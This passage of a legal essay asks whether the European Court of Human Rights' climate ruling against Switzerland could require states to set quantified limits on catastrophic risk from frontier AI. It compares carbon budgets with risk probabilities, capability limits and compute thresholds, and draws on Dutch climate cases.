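Winter, who had advised groups that intervened in the case, doubts that territory is still a good boundary for human rights. He notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds a state responsible for harm abroad if it controls the activity that causes it. He accepts that such a rule needs limits, and suggests that one could be that the harm must be catastrophic. An AI catastrophe would clearly meet that condition, but the Strasbourg court has not adopted the idea.

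The Swiss judgment may support a narrower duty. The Court was willing to consider emissions from making Switzerland's imports abroad, as far as they affect people in Switzerland. By analogy, a state could have to regulate foreign AI models that people use on its territory. That duty would cover a chatbot sold in Zurich but not a model that helps someone start a pandemic on another continent.

### Why emissions needed a total

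Even if states must regulate AI developers, the association would still have to show that they must set quantified risk targets. The Court's reasons for requiring numbers in the climate case were partly specific to climate change. It said it would be "neither adequate nor appropriate" to apply its earlier environmental case law directly to climate change, and developed a new approach to suit the differences. Applying that new approach to AI calls for the same caution.

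The Court pointed out that greenhouse gases have no single source and come from ordinary activities such as heating, transport and farming. CO2 isn't poisonous at normal concentrations, and the harm comes from the combined amount. A regulator can't protect people by closing one dangerous installation, because no such installation exists, so only a total shows whether the state is doing enough.

Frontier AI looks more like the Mühleberg nuclear plant. A small number of companies train the most capable models, regulators know which companies they are, and a state could license or forbid each model. The European Court of Human Rights' older case law deals with this kind of danger and has generally not required a numerical limit. In a case about night flights at Heathrow, the Court held that governments may decide without "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect of the matter. In its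 *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), it told the state to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform, none of which is a numerical limit on pollution.

The association's best answer is that AI risk can add up much as emissions do. An authority that licenses each model separately could approve many small increases in risk without noticing their sum, which a running total would show. This is a good argument for quantifying the combined risk, but a weak one for the claim that no licensing system can work without a number.

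The climate judgment gives little guidance on how closely a quantified target must be tied to protecting people. *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) argues that the Court discussed causation at length but hardly used it. The Court recognised that a state is responsible for failing to take measures that have a real prospect of reducing harm, as long as they don't impose a disproportionate burden. It did not return to either test when it found the violation, and Stoyanova thinks the resulting duties remained abstract.

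That omission mattered little in the Swiss case, because lower total CO2 emissions lead to less warming. But a judge in an AI case would have to address the question. The association would have to show that a numerical limit would probably have stopped a dangerous release that a careful regulator without one would have allowed.

### Agreed goals and agreed science

How much freedom a state has depends on what states have already agreed. In the climate case, the Court gave Switzerland little freedom over its aims and a lot over its methods. It reviewed the aims more strictly because of the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about what was at stake, and states' commitments to carbon neutrality. The threat from AI may be as grave, but the consensus and the commitments are much weaker.

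| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal | Well below 2°C and efforts towards 1.5°C, in the Paris Agreement | No agreed level of risk |
| Promises by states | National pledges and net zero dates | A promise in Seoul in 2024 to define thresholds, which states did not keep by their own deadline |
| Treaty on human rights | The Court reads the Convention in light of the climate treaties | The Council of Europe's AI convention, with general principles only |
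| Scientific assessment | The IPCC, which estimates the remaining world budget | The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence |

The Council of Europe's AI convention would be the natural starting point for the Strasbourg court. The convention, which governments adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature that September, binds only states that ratify it. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that it doesn't address extinction. According to its explanatory report, the drafters deliberately kept the principles very general. A judge could cite the convention to show that states accept a duty to manage AI risks, but could not derive a numerical risk limit from it.

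The scientific side is somewhat stronger. The Court relies on the IPCC because governments set it up, independent experts write its reports, and it has procedures for review and correcting errors. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, has a similar purpose. More than 30 countries support it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it. But it does not include an equivalent of the IPCC's estimate of the remaining carbon budget, and experts still disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

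Agreement doesn't have to be universal. O'Leary (2026), a former president of the Strasbourg court, notes in *Courts and climate change* that the United States has left the Paris Agreement, the IPCC and the UN climate convention. She found that IPCC reports and states' own commitments were central to the successful national climate cases that preceded that court's own climate judgment. European states remain bound by their commitments despite the US withdrawals. Similarly, 27 of the Convention's 46 states belong to the European Union and share an AI law with a compute threshold. A court might treat this as a common European standard for deciding which models need scrutiny, but it couldn't treat it as agreement on how much risk is acceptable, because the law doesn't set a limit.

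Two Dutch cases show how much the science matters. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the Convention when it upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. Scientists and governments had long held that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40%. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued the oil company Shell, and in 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

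The Hague Court of Appeal overturned that order in November 2024. The judges agreed, partly on the basis of human rights, that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. But they found no scientific agreement on a percentage that an individual company like Shell had to meet, so they declined to set one. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court in 2025.

The appeal judges in the Shell case were applying Dutch civil law to a company, whose duties differ from a state's. An AI case today would probably still end the same way, with a duty to limit the danger but no particular figure. The judges even had a stronger basis for setting a figure than an AI court would, because scientists can calculate how far the world as a whole has to cut its emissions, and nobody can make a similar calculation for AI.

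### What would count as an equivalent number

If a court asked for quantification, the state would have to choose what to quantify. Under the climate judgment, an equivalent to a carbon budget had to describe the cause of the harm, cover the whole period up to net zero and be tied to a goal. The state also had to provide evidence that it was meeting its targets.

A maximum probability of catastrophe is the most direct way to state a goal. A state that accepted at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe killing more than a million people would have told its citizens what it was aiming for. It would struggle to show that it was complying, because assessors' estimates vary so much, but it could publish their best estimate and upper bound and explain its decision. That would at least be an attempt at quantification, which the Court found missing in Switzerland.

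Compute thresholds have the opposite problem. A state could easily show that no developer had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not how this had affected the risk. A threshold for each model also doesn't limit the number of models, just as an exhaust limit for each car doesn't limit the number of cars. And since developers keep learning to do more with the same compute, a state would have to lower its threshold regularly. The climate judgment already has a rule for this, which requires states to keep their targets up to date using the best available evidence. A threshold that triggers duties, like the one in EU law, is less like a carbon budget because it doesn't limit anything.

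A capability limit can be a reasonable equivalent of a carbon budget for one kind of harm. A state could forbid the release of any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and require trials to test for this. It would need separate limits for hacking and loss of control, and nobody could add the limits into a total.

Another weakness of many existing capability thresholds is that companies wrote them. EU rules let each developer define its own criteria for acceptable risk. A government that relied on those criteria would have a weaker defence than Switzerland, which relied on its pledge under the Paris Agreement. The Court rejected that defence even though the Swiss government had written the pledge itself.

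The most defensible answer would combine risk probabilities, capability limits and compute thresholds. A state could publish the probability of harm it is willing to accept, use it to set capability limits for particular harms, and explain how it derived those limits. The regulator would then use compute thresholds to decide which models to examine. A court could review each step of that reasoning without estimating the risk itself.

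### Three things a court could demand

Whether an AI case would succeed depends mostly on what the applicant asks for. A court could require a state to try to estimate the risk and publish the result, to keep to a number the state has already chosen, or to adopt a particular number. These orders would need very different amounts of support from precedent.

The demand to estimate and publish is the strongest, since it hardly depends on the climate judgment. The Court's general environmental case law already requires governments to make it possible to predict and evaluate the effects of harmful activities in advance. It also requires them to give the public the conclusions of relevant studies, so that people can assess the risks they face. The 2025 judgment on Norwegian oil exploration added that the state has to quantify a project's emissions before approving it. For AI, a state could comply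 by publishing wide ranges with their assumptions, and it could say frankly which links it can't estimate. It would lose if it had made no serious attempt, or if it held an assessment and kept all of it secret. (It could probably withhold details that would help an attacker.)

A duty to publish an honest range can apply even when risk estimates are uncertain and disputed, because it doesn't require anyone to claim more knowledge than they have. It would also make it harder for a government to rely on a developer's low figure without saying so.

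Holding a state to a number it set itself is nearly as well supported. States have to apply their rules in practice, the Court gives weight to breaches of domestic law, and it criticised Switzerland for missing its 2020 emissions target. This doesn't require scientific consensus on the figure, because the state has already chosen it. But failing to apply one measure isn't automatically a violation, since a state may protect people by other means. In the EU, the European Commission rather than national governments enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so an applicant would first have to show that a national government was responsible for the failure.

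On its own, this demand would also discourage states from setting numbers, or encourage them to set very loose ones, because a government can't breach a limit on AI risk that it hasn't set. The duty to estimate and publish would partly correct this, since a government that had published an alarming estimate would find it harder to justify having no limit.

A court is very unlikely to impose a particular number soon. The Court didn't impose one on Switzerland, even though it had the IPCC's carbon budgets to draw on. It said judges can't replace the legislature and the executive, and that conflicting interests must be weighed through democratic decisions even given the existential risks of climate change. The Shell ruling and the Court's view of nuclear power as a policy choice also support this conclusion. For AI, a judge would have no agreed source for a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

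Judges could still ask a government to justify a number that differs sharply from its other standards. Dutch law limits the yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind a main flood defence. If the Dutch government announced that it would accept a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of human extinction by AI, it would be accepting twenty times that risk for every resident. The government might have good reasons, such as the medical benefits of AI or its own inability to control foreign developers. A court could require it to state those reasons and could reject them if they were plainly inadequate, without deciding what the right number is.
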